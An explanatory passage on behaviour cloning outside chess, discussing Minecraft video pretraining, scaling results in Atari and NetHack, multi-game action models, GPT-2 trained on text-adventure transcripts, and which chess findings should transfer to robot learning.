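Baker and colleagues point out that chess, Go and StarCraft are rare in already having large collections of recorded actions. Online videos of Minecraft show the screen but not the player's key presses, so the team paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a person will do next. The model identified 90.6 per cent of key presses correctly.

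Baker and colleagues used a model to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video, then trained a network with 500 million parameters to predict those actions from the current and earlier frames. The network learned to chop down trees, make planks and build crafting tables, which players need for more advanced tools. A practised player needs about 970 consecutive actions to make a crafting table. The network made only 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for paid human players. After further training on recordings of people building a simple house, it made 213 times as many.

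Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train networks to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with rewards for each item needed along the way. A network that started from random weights received almost no reward. One that started from the cloned policy got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces, but never learned to smelt iron, probably because the clone almost never did so. When they first trained the clone further on videos of the early game, reinforcement learning produced a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 12 per cent for people. Training also penalised the network for drifting away from the cloned policy. Without this penalty, progress stopped early, apparently because the network lost skills before it reached the point where they would bring a reward.

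These results agree with the chess experiments, where reward also depended on imitation to make useful actions likely enough to try.

Tuyls and colleagues tested how much cloning improves with more data and larger networks. In eight Atari games and in NetHack, the loss fell smoothly as they used more computation, and clones with a lower loss scored higher. The Atari clones matched their experts in all but one game. In NetHack, the best clone scored 7,784, above the previous best of 4,504 for learning from recordings alone, but the program it imitated averaged about 17,000. Their curves suggest that more computation alone would not raise the clone's score to that level.

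One likely reason for the gap is hidden information. The NetHack program stores extensive records of what it has seen and checks its inventory, which earlier clones usually could not see. Tuyls and colleagues found that the loss kept falling as the clone's context grew to about 4,096 steps, and that adding the inventory reduced it further. They measured the effect on the loss, not the score, so they did not establish how much of the gap hidden information explains. A chess transcript never leaves out part of the board, though it does leave out the players' calculations.

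### Models for many games

More recent projects train one model on many games. Reinforcement learning is hard to use for this because it needs a score or result from each game, whereas behaviour cloning needs only recordings. *Pixels to Play* (2025) also notes that policies trained with reinforcement learning often play very differently from people.

*NitroGen* (2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games, with the players' actions extracted automatically. The model can fight in 3D action games, make precise jumps in 2D platform games and explore procedurally generated worlds. On games not in its training data, its success rate was up to 52 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. An increase from 40 to about 61 per cent, for example, would be a gain of that size.

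*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance Seed, describes a model that outputs keyboard and mouse actions. It was trained on more than 500 billion tokens of recorded behaviour and other data, using a modified loss to reduce causal confusion. The model succeeded about twice as often as the previous best model on open-ended Minecraft tasks, and came close to first-time human players in unfamiliar 3D browser games. It also outperformed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in first-person shooters.

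A new game is a much harder test than a new chess position because the rules, the pictures and the goal can all change. These models' success is therefore good evidence that cloning can produce skills that transfer between environments. *Game-TARS* is weaker evidence about cloning alone, because its model also learned from other kinds of data and can reason before it acts.

### Text adventures

Text adventures lie between chess transcripts and video games. The record is plain text, as in chess, but it contains descriptions of the world as well as the player's commands. A player might read about a room with a nailed-up door and a large rug, then type "move rug" and find a trap door. Other facts about the world stay hidden. The game Zork I has a vocabulary of 697 words, which makes more than 200 billion four-word commands possible, almost all of them useless.

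Yao and colleagues took the smallest GPT-2 model, already trained on ordinary English, and trained it further on 426 transcripts of people playing 590 games. The model received the previous description, the previous command and the current description, and the loss covered only the words of the next command. This is the usual form of behaviour cloning, because each command is paired with a description of the situation.

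They then tested the model on 28 games it had never seen. The model proposed 30 commands in each state, and a separate network learned by reinforcement learning which of them earned points. This combination scored 69 per cent more on average than the best earlier method that did not receive a list of valid commands. In eight games, it also outscored methods that did receive one.

The result shows that transcripts can teach a model which actions are worth trying, even in unfamiliar games. But the other network chose the commands and practised on each game, so the result does not show that the model could play well by itself. The model must also have learned much of what it knows about doors and rugs from its earlier training on web text.

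Producing valid commands required little understanding of the situation. Yao and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a much simpler model that counted which words follow each other in commands and combined common verbs with nouns from the current description. Each model's first 15 suggestions included about 30 per cent of the valid commands. A high rate of valid actions is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the state, as it was in the version of Connect Four with very tall columns.

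### What should carry over from chess

The chess results on reinforcement learning should carry over best, since Baker and colleagues found the same pattern in Minecraft and Wagenmaker and colleagues found it with robots. A clone's usual behaviour should also remain a poor guide to what it can do, because extra training on a few selected recordings greatly improved the Minecraft network, much as Karvonen's skill vector improved his chess network's play after random openings.

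The benefit of a low temperature should carry over to discrete actions, such as key presses, if players' errors are scattered. Averaging continuous actions is less safe. If half the demonstrators steer left around a post and half steer right, a clone that minimises the squared error steers straight into the post. A policy that represents both routes avoids this, but it then has to keep to one.

Skills will probably transfer more easily than goals. Mészáros and colleagues' network still moved the pieces legally in Horde chess but lost most of its games, because winning required something different. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in robots that watch a person do a task and then have to do it themselves. Nine models did about as well when the objects had been moved or looked different as when they were unchanged. Performance fell sharply when the robot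 had to reach the same goal with another kind of object, such as filling a cup from a tap after seeing a person use a teapot. On tasks missing from their training, all the models succeeded less than 13 per cent of the time.

An internal board emerges largely because chess records leave out the position. A camera shows most of the scene directly, so a robot policy has less to reconstruct. Cloning could still produce a representation of things the camera misses, such as the contents of a closed drawer, but only if the recorded history reveals them and the demonstrator's actions depend on them.

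The close link between prediction and play may also be partly specific to chess and similar games. Shen and colleagues could predict a network's success at puzzles almost perfectly from its loss on human games, and Tuyls and colleagues found a strong link in Atari and NetHack. In Minecraft, however, Baker and colleagues found that loss did not consistently track performance. Robot policies with a lower loss have also sometimes performed worse. Researchers who train robots by behaviour cloning therefore cannot rely on loss to choose between two policies, although chess researchers often can.

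Many of the chess tests have no exact equivalent outside chess. The same-position test works because the rules determine when two histories lead to the same state, but two runs of a robot never end in exactly the same state. A program can check every chess move for legality, and an engine can score thousands of positions in a few hours. To measure a robot policy, people usually have to set up the objects and watch each trial. With 50 trials and a success rate of 30 per cent, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.
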